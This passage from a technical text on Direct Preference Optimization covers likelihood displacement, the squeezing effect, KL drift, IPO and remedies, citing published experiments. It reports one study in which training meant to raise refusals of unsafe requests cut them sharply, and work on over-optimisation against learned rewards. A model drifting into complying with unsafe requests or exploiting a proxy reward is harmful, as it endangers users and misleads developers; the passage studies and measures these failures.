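Pair accuracy usually means the share of pairs with a positive margin. The margin is positive when the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference did, so a pair can count as correct while the policy still favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues point out that the loss can also fall in this case. Logging the share of pairs where π(y_w|x) exceeds π(y_l|x) as well shows how often the policy itself favours the preferred response.

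Changes in response length are easy to overlook because DPO trains only on stored responses. A developer has to sample new responses at intervals to see whether the model's answers are getting longer. Length also affects the log-probability curves. Each response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long responses dominate the averages. Plotting log-probability per token helps when lengths vary a lot.

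The two log-probabilities are worth plotting separately because the margin combines them. An extreme example comes from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trained GPT-2 Medium on only 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data:

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

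The average preferred response had become about e⁶¹ times less likely, though a plot of the gap alone would look like steady success. By the end, the weight on easy pairs was close to zero, so they contributed almost nothing to the gradient.

### A falling loss and a less likely answer

A single pair shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and that training changes these to −45 and −60. The log-ratios are −5 and −18. At β = 0.1, the margin is

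0.1 × (−5 − (−18)) = 1.3

The margin has risen from 0 to 1.3, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24. The implicit reward now gives the correct label a probability of 79%. But the preferred response is e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than before, and the rejected one is about 66 million times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between these changes in log-probability, so it would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability had risen to −33.5 and the rejected one's had fallen to −48.5.

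Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must gain the probability that the preferred ones lose. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

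Several groups reported the effect in 2024, including Pal and colleagues in *Smaug*, and it persists in later models and data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked 92,900 preferred summaries while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them, and found that many were far less likely after one epoch. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, so it isn't only a side effect of memorising the training pairs.

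### One equation for two probabilities

The simplest cause is that the loss doesn't say where the two probabilities should be. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show that reaching a given margin on a pair only requires

π(y_w|x) = η π(y_l|x)

where η depends on the margin, β and the reference. This is one equation with two unknowns. Both probabilities can shrink towards zero together and still satisfy it. The same is true of IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, so limiting the margin doesn't remove the problem.

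They also derive the DPO loss from a different starting point. In place of the full KL penalty, they use

β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

with the sum running only over responses in the dataset. Following the usual derivation from there leads to the same loss. But this partial sum can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence, so a policy can earn a bonus by making all the stored responses less likely. Asadi and colleagues prove that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as a stored one, the best policy cuts the stored response to at most 1/e of its reference probability, or 37%. A typical prompt has only two stored responses, so the condition nearly always holds.

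This is suggestive, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a real run. The same loss can be derived from the full KL penalty, and nothing in the loss gives a reason to prefer one derivation over the other. The proof describes the best policy for the altered objective, but training follows the gradient from the SFT model and stops well short of any optimum.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument for a stronger claim, that the log-probability of preferred responses must fall. The argument is that the average log-ratio over the reference's own responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. This identity is correct, but the average includes rejected responses as well as preferred ones, so it doesn't make a fall in preferred responses unavoidable. In the three-response example at β = 1, the target policy raises the log-probability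 of the preferred response by 0.30 on average over pairs of different responses, and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.39.

### Similar responses fall together

The loss allows both probabilities to fall, but something else must cause them to fall. One possible cause is that the network uses the same parameters for every response, so lowering the probability of one response also tends to lower the probability of similar ones.

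Pal and colleagues blamed pairs of nearly identical texts, which have a small edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other). If two solutions to a mathematics problem differ in a single digit, the tokens before that digit have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel in the margin. After the digit, the contexts are almost the same, so the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, and what remains can lower the probability of the correct solution. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO harmed mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so probability taken from the correct solution is likely to move to wrong ones.

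Razin and colleagues found that displacement can occur even with one-token responses and a single training example. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability in each run, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
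| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

In the runs that trained the third model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the tokens that gained probability were other spellings of "Yes", such as lowercase "yes", so the displacement was harmless. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

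The explanation comes from the model's last layer, which holds a vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the network's current hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have two entries, the first for how ordinary a reply is and the second for how negative it is: (1, 2) for "No", (0, 3) for "Never" and (1, −2) for "Yes". The direction is then (1, −1). Moving one unit that way changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" has risen, because the subtraction removed much of what the two negative answers had in common.

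For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states along the two responses, the score is

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means more similar responses. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different score. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance did not predict the fall. This counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation when it is applied to general instruction data, although edit distance may still be informative for datasets whose answers differ by only a word or two.

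### How training to refuse reduced refusals

The paper's most worrying result comes from a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They sampled two responses to each request and labelled refusals as preferred, letting a reward model choose when both responses refused or neither did. They then trained each model with DPO.

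On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As in the "No" and "Never" example, probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, which here was compliance.

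This experiment is good evidence of a real hazard, because the models had no competing goal such as staying helpful. A single error is also easy to see in this experiment. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, and they infer that displacement in that setting is often benign.

### Pushing down unlikely text

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) identified a further cause, called the squeezing effect. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. When a gradient step lowers one token's log-probability, it raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability, so tokens that are already likely get the largest boost.

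Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the third. The scores change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability even though the step didn't target it. The first gains 0.056, far more than the 0.008 the third lost. If the step had pushed down the first token, the other two would both have gained.

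The effect is therefore strongest when the rejected text is already unlikely. This is common in DPO, because stored responses may come from another model or from people. Training may also continue to lower a rejected response's probability long after it has become unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the preferred and rejected responses and rephrased versions of both, and all of them became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the model's top choice of token at each position in the preferred responses. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses had raised this total by less, from −130 to −90. The top choices need not form a good answer,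 and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

The shrinking weight in the gradient should limit the damage, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which found squeezing in models that process images as well as text, argues that the weight often doesn't shrink enough. When the rejected response is easy to tell from the chosen one, the loss is small, but the remaining downward push can still be large and noisy. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also observed that the probability of already unlikely responses fell disproportionately in Pythia-410M.

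However, removing the downward push would be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO update and found that, later in training, the downward half affected behaviour on unfamiliar data. That half may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

### When both responses should fall

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that a fall in the probability of both stored responses can be desirable. If neither is the best available response, a good policy should move probability from both to something better.

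The formula for the target policy supports this. A response becomes more likely than it was under the reference only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is about 1.06 in the three-response example at β = 0.5. For the pair with rewards of 1 and 0, the target policy lowers the probability of the preferred response from 0.30 to 0.27 and that of the rejected one from 0.60 to 0.07, while the response with a reward of 2 rises from 0.10 to 0.66. This example shows that the standard RLHF objective sometimes encourages both probabilities in a pair to fall, although Asadi and colleagues write that it does not encourage the joint fall they found in their altered objective.

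The pair contains no information about the third response, so the policy has to learn what a better answer looks like from other prompts. Song and colleagues show that this kind of generalisation can lead DPO to the best response even when that response is missing from the data. Without such generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses. In the refusal experiment, the network generalised in the wrong direction.

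A falling curve for preferred responses is therefore a reason to investigate, but log-probabilities alone don't show whether anything is wrong. Sampling responses to held-out prompts at several checkpoints and judging their quality is a more direct check. If the samples improve while the preferred responses in the dataset become less likely, the drop is probably harmless.

### Remedies and their evidence

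The most common remedy adds a supervised term to the loss:

L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x)

The coefficient on the preferred response's gradient becomes βσ(−m) + α, while the rejected response's stays at βσ(−m). At β = 0.1, both start at 0.05 in ordinary DPO, so an α of 0.05 doubles the preferred response's initial coefficient. The added α also doesn't shrink as the margin grows. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that preferred responses mostly kept their probability in length-normalised DPO with such a term, but did not test training without it. The drawback is that the term teaches the policy to imitate the preferred responses even when they are mediocre.

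Filtering changes the training data instead. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose by more than they did with the supervised term. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, refusal rates dropped again. Calculating the scores takes just one pass through the dataset. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss, though, and the right cutoff is probably different for datasets with fewer near-duplicates. Developers can also avoid some of the problem by collecting pairs whose responses differ in the respect that matters. In the same experiment, DPO on a more varied set of human-labelled responses caused no displacement.

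Ren and Sutherland's remedy looks odd at first. They ran supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, then ordinary DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely beforehand, so that pushing them down squeezes less. Two AI judges compared the results with those of the usual procedure:

| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
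|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree. The method would be risky if the rejected responses were harmful.

Other proposals change how the optimiser handles the downward push. *Gradient-Gated DPO* restrains some of the gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to steps in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser designed to avoid them.

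Asadi and colleagues' method, Constrained Controlled DPO (C2-DPO), supplies the missing second equation. It asks that the two log-ratios add up to zero, so that one response can fall only if the other rises. Together with a positive margin, this guarantees that the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. In practice they use a penalty instead of a strict rule:

L_DPO + λ [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]²

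For the pair whose log-probabilities went from −40 and −42 to −45 and −60, the log-ratios add up to −23, so the penalty is 529λ. If the log-probabilities had moved to −33.5 and −48.5 instead, the margin would be the same and the penalty would be zero. DPO already calculates all four log-probabilities, so the method needs no extra passes through the models. It resembles the penalty on a pair's combined probability that Im and colleagues later added to SimPO.

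Asadi and colleagues tested C2-DPO on two datasets and three models with up to 13 billion parameters. It scored higher than DPO and several other methods on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions marked by an AI judge. The journal version by Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026) also reports improvements over DPO. These results support using the penalty, but the guarantee is a drawback when both stored responses are poor. The target policy may then need to lower the probability of both, as it does in the three-response example at β = 0.5, and a large λ would prevent this. A developer who expects better answers than those in the dataset should keep λ small or collect better responses first.

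## Checking that the model has stayed near the reference

The objective behind DPO penalises reverse KL, but a DPO run never measures it, because training uses only stored responses. A policy can therefore have a low loss and still write text that the reference model would almost never produce, either because the labels are too one-sided or because the data leave out responses that the policy comes to favour.

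### Measuring the reverse KL

To measure the reverse KL, a developer generates N responses from the trained policy, scores each one with both models and averages the log-ratios:

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ (1/N) Σ [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Estimating the KL from sampled responses requires no labels or reward model. The estimate is unbiased, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes. The true KL is never negative, but a small sample can give a negative estimate because some sampled responses are less likely under the policy than under the reference.

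The responses used to estimate the reverse KL must come from the trained policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, the target policy's reverse KL is 0.30, but averaging the same log-ratios over the reference policy's responses gives −0.27, the negative of the forward KL. The policy should also generate at temperature 1, without filtering out improbable tokens, because any other setting changes the distribution being sampled.

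Log-ratios add up over tokens, so runs are only comparable if they use the same length limit. Dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response before averaging gives a result that is not a KL divergence and can even be negative. Suppose the reference gives a 10-token answer 60% of the time and a 200-token answer 40% of the time, and training changes this to 30% and 70%. The reverse KL is 0.18, but the average of the length-divided log-ratios is −0.02. This problem is relevant to DPO because DPO often makes answers longer. Dividing the average log-ratio by the average length avoids it.

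*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a less noisy estimate. The simple estimate uses only the log-ratio of the sampled token at each position. The paper's method also samples responses, but at each position it calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions by summing over the vocabulary. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.5 each. The simple estimate for that position is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise, while the exact calculation always gives their weighted average, 0.37. Scoring a response already produces these probabilities, so the method needs no extra passes through either model.

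### When the labels are unanimous

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the KL penalty stops working when one response always wins. Let h be the log-ratio gap of a pair:

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO margin for a pair is βh, where h is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference on y_w minus the same log-ratio on y_l. If a share p of the labels favours y_w, the loss on the pair is lowest when the margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), which means h = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

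| Share of labels for y_w | Best gap, β = 0.1 | Best gap, β = 1 | Best gap, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In the first two rows, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. In the last row, increasing β makes no difference, because the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability at any β.

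Unanimous labels are normal in preference data, since a pair with a single label is always unanimous. Even when a pair has three labels and only 80% of people would prefer one response, all three labels favour it 51% of the time.

The problem comes from measuring preferences in log-odds. Azar and colleagues define a general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that the policy's response is preferred to another response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) when the Bradley-Terry model holds. With this Ψ, raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% increases Ψ(p) about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and Ψ(p) goes to infinity as the preference approaches 100%.

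RLHF uses the same labels, so in theory its reward model should give infinite reward gaps too. Azar and colleagues point out that in practice reward models underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise them. This keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

One test of the argument used three responses, A, B and C, with one label per pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave A nearly all the probability at every β tested. But the argument concerns the minimum of the loss, and a language model trained for an epoch or two stops far short of it. The model's parameters also affect many pairs at once, and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap between preferred and rejected responses. The learning rate and the length of the run may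 therefore do more than β to keep a DPO policy near its reference.

### IPO: aiming at a finite gap

Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. The reward of a response y is then p(y ≻ μ), its chance of beating a response drawn from μ, the policy that generated the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty. The derivation of the target policy works as before, and for any two responses the target's log-ratio gap is

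h*(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β

which is never more than 1/β. IPO trains the policy to match these gaps by minimising the squared error.

The average win rates p(y ≻ μ) are unknown, but a single label can replace their difference. Let I be 1 if y beats y′ and 0 if it loses. Azar and colleagues prove that minimising E[(h − I/β)²] leads to the same policy, provided that y and y′ are independent draws from μ. Let u(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so that h = u(y) − u(y′). Apart from constants, the two expanded losses could differ only in the terms containing E[h × I] and E[h × (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))]. Both expectations equal E[(2p(y ≻ μ) − 1) u(y)], because the average of p(y ≻ μ) over μ is one half.

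Every labelled pair supplies two data points, one in each order. The first has a gap of h and I = 1, and the second has a gap of −h and I = 0. Their average squared error is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, which makes the preferred response about 148 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference. If the gap grows beyond 5, IPO's gradient reduces it. DPO would still be widening the gap at 5, since the pair's weight in DPO's gradient has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

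If there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and annotators always prefer the same one, IPO's target gives the preferred response a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's target gives it a probability of 100% at all three values of β.

### What IPO gives up

As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, IPO with one label per pair targets a margin of ½ however easy or hard the comparison is. This margin corresponds to a preference of 62%. IPO therefore pushes too hard on near-ties and not hard enough on pairs where one response is clearly better. Repeated labels reduce the problem because conflicting labels pull the best gap toward zero. If 80% of labels favour y_w, the best gap at β = 0.1 is 3 instead of 5.

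IPO's target also depends on which responses the developer sampled, whereas DPO's does not if the Bradley-Terry model holds, labels are unlimited, the policy can represent the target and every response appears in the data. Suppose three responses have rewards of (1, 0, −5), the reference is neutral and β is 0.1. If 90% of the sampled responses are the third one, the first two almost always win, so their average win rates are close and IPO's target favours the first over the second by only 1.3 to 1. If the third makes up 10% of the samples and the other two are equally common, the odds are 8 to 1, even though people's preferences are the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When a few good responses compete with a long tail of poor ones, sampling more of the good ones makes IPO's policy more concentrated.

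Papers also disagree about how well IPO keeps the policy near the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says that the squared loss ensures the policy stays regularised toward the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not the probability of either. The objection is correct when the data omit some of the responses that the policy can produce, as they nearly always do for language models. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the data to cover every response that the reference can produce, and their appendix shows that the solution is not unique otherwise.

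### Responses missing from the data

Suppose a reference policy gives three responses probabilities of (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001), and the dataset compares only the first two. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| Policy | Log-ratio gap between the first two | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.666, 0.333, 0.001) | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.69 | 4.2 |

Both policies make the first response twice as likely as the second, so they have the same loss under DPO and IPO. If β is 1 and two-thirds of people prefer the first response, both minimise the DPO loss exactly. Yet the second policy gives the third response 70% of the time, 700 times as often as the reference did, and the labels give no information about that response's quality.

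RLHF could also reach the second policy, but only if the reward model scored the third response far above the others. By the odds formula, the third response's reward would have to be 7.5 higher than the first's at β = 1, but only 0.75 higher at β = 0.1, so a small β makes this protection much weaker.

The second policy is a case of likelihood displacement. Both stored responses have become less likely, and we would have to sample from the policy to find out where the probability went.

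Reweighting the stored responses does not solve the problem. In principle, a developer could estimate the reverse KL by weighting each of the reference's responses by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). But the third response has a weight of 700 and would appear on average once in every thousand responses, so most sets of a few hundred would miss it and give a badly wrong estimate.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using two contradictory labels on one pair. Any policy that gives the two responses equal probability minimises the loss, whether that probability is one half or almost zero. They also fine-tuned a small recurrent network on a short sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability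 to sequences outside the data. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that gradient descent can find these solutions.

### How much coverage DPO and RLHF need

Song and colleagues turn the example into a general result about coverage. They consider data sampled from the reference policy and define two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant C such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

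π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

Global coverage requires that no policy give a response more than C times the probability the reference gives it. One possible policy always gives the same response, so the reference must give each response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is below some limit.

In the example above, the global constant is 1,000, because a policy could always give the third response. But a policy with a reverse KL of at most 0.1 can give the third response no more than about 3.7% of the time, so the local constant for that limit is only about 37.

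Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can have an almost perfect implicit reward on the reference's responses and still score minus infinity on the objective. Their proof uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference. Suppose the policy's implicit reward is too low by a small amount δ on each of the first two. Their probabilities are then e^(−δ/β) times what they should be, and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the average squared error in the reward is only 0.0001, but the policy gives the third response 9.5% of the time. The reverse KL is infinite because the reference never gives that response. They prove a similar result for IPO.

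Online RLHF avoids this failure if the learned reward r̂ is bounded. Suppose it always lies between −R′ and R′. Then the policy that maximises the penalised objective satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

The idea of the proof is that drift must pay for itself. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy must score at least as well as the reference:

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂]

The two average rewards can differ by at most 2R′, and dividing by β gives the bound. Song and colleagues derive the same inequality from the formula for the target policy, using Jensen's inequality to bound log Z(x). Because the KL is bounded, RLHF needs only local coverage. If the average squared error of the reward is ε, RLHF's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the local coverage constant. The bound for DPO has the same form, but C is the global constant,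 which is at least as large as the local one.

Developers routinely clip or normalise the output of a reward model, but DPO has no separate reward model. It also sets no limit on its implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which rises as the policy makes a response more likely relative to the reference.

These guarantees can be weak in practice. Real models give every response some probability, so the reverse KL is finite and global coverage holds. But if the reference gives some text a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, C is at least e¹⁰⁰ and the guarantee for DPO is too loose to be useful. The guarantee for RLHF can also be loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL is 20, which allows a large change from the reference. Song and colleagues also note that limiting the KL does not by itself keep the ratio π/π_ref small, so local coverage remains a separate assumption.

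The theorem about DPO is also a worst-case result. A terrible policy with a low loss exists, but training may not find it. Generalisation can instead lead DPO to good responses outside the data. Song and colleagues removed generalisation by treating 500 responses as unrelated, and trained on comparisons among half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the other half, although the training data contained no information about their rewards.

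### Adding the penalty back

If DPO's difficulty is that nothing limits its reverse KL, an obvious remedy is to measure the KL during training and penalise it. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization. They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it has no connection with Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO. The loss is

L_DPO + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

Each step works as follows:

1. Calculate the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs.
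2. Generate two new responses to each of a batch of prompts from the current policy.
3. Calculate the log-ratio of each new response.
4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss and to make new responses with large log-ratios less likely.

The last step uses the same kind of update as reinforcement learning, with the log-ratio as a negative reward. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a value model.

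Song and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with β = 0.05, λ = 0.0001 and three random seeds. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 69 is at least 1.3 per token. On average, each token the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO policy chose was at least about 3.7 times as likely under that policy as under the reference. HyPO reduced the KL by 29% for this model and 40% for the smaller one, and the win rates rose. When Song and colleagues continued training for five epochs, HyPO also limited further drift better than DPO did.

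The drop in KL is unsurprising, because HyPO penalises KL directly. The higher win rates are more informative, since they suggest that some of DPO's drift was harmful and not just a side effect of learning. But a KL of 49 is still large, so HyPO reduces drift without eliminating it.

The chat results are harder to interpret because HyPO also penalized length in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for all of its advantage over DPO. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the average MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

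Generating text also removes much of DPO's speed advantage. An epoch of summarisation training took 1 to 2 hours with DPO and 4 to 5 with HyPO. For chat, an epoch took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO.

### How quality changes as the KL grows

Some drift is necessary, because a policy with a reverse KL of zero is identical to the reference. Over-optimisation begins when further drift lowers quality even though the training objective is still improving.

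Researchers first measured this carefully in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for a second reward model, and they trained policies against the second while tracking the score from the first. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of the form

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

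The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. When both are positive, the curve rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR data, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then declined.

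In runs with a small β, which allowed the most drift, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as training continued and the KL kept growing. Most of the data was still new to them when the decline began, so repeated passes over the same pairs can't explain it.

IPO ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, as expected from Azar and colleagues' argument. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Size also mattered, with the 1-billion-parameter models drifting furthest and deteriorating almost immediately. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the peak is unlikely to be in the same place for a current model, but the same method can be used to find it.

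Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the DPO win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the data are evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL grows, but not for this formula in particular. The curves also don't prove that the KL itself causes the decline, because the KL and the number of training steps increase together.

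The usual training measurements, loss and accuracy on preference pairs, had little relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both the training measurements and the win rate, and it disappeared among models of the same size. This is strong evidence against choosing a checkpoint by its loss.

Longer answers explain only part of the problem. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the trade-off between KL and win rate changed, but the win rate still fell at high KL.

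### Fresh data and limits on drift

Responses missing from the preference data let the policy drift, so a natural remedy is to collect new pairs from the current policy. The labels then cover what the policy generates. If the third response in the earlier example were poor, it would soon appear in the new pairs and be labeled the worse response.

Chen and colleagues analyse training over many rounds, where each round's policy generates the next round's preference pairs and partly replaces the reference. They prove that this process can fail if the updates are large and nearly all the data come from the latest policy. When preferences are circular, so that people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can swing between responses without settling. When one response is clearly best, the policy can collapse onto it. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and they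 find similar behaviour when they analyse DPO. New samples improve coverage but can also make the policy lose variety faster, and mixing in data from other sources reduces that risk.

If the reference changes between rounds, the developer should also measure the KL from the original model, which shows the total drift.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* limits drift more directly. Its method, ComPO, tries small random changes to the model and moves toward those that make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The theoretical version of online ComPO discards any update that would push the policy's reverse KL above a set limit, and keeps the old policy instead. The policy therefore always stays within the limit, and the paper proves a performance guarantee that needs only local coverage, like Song and colleagues' result for RLHF.

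Calculating the exact KL of every proposed policy is impractical, so the practical version samples responses from the current policy and takes smaller steps when their average log-ratio per token is high. This control doesn't enforce the KL limit, and the guarantee no longer applies. The per-token average can also have the wrong sign, as in the example with short and long answers. Adding the control still raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.4 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.1 for Gemma-3-4B-it. These scores measure judged quality, not how much the control reduced the KL.

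Another approach replaces reverse KL with a divergence that penalises very large ratios more heavily, such as chi-squared.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure works for any DPO run, and it needs only the two models, some prompts and a way to judge responses.

1. **Fix the prompts and settings.** Set aside a few hundred prompts that are not in the training data, including some of a kind that the data cover poorly. Use temperature 1, no filter on improbable tokens and the same length limit throughout.
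2. **Measure before training.** As with the margins at the first training step, every log-ratio should be zero if the reference is a copy of the starting policy.
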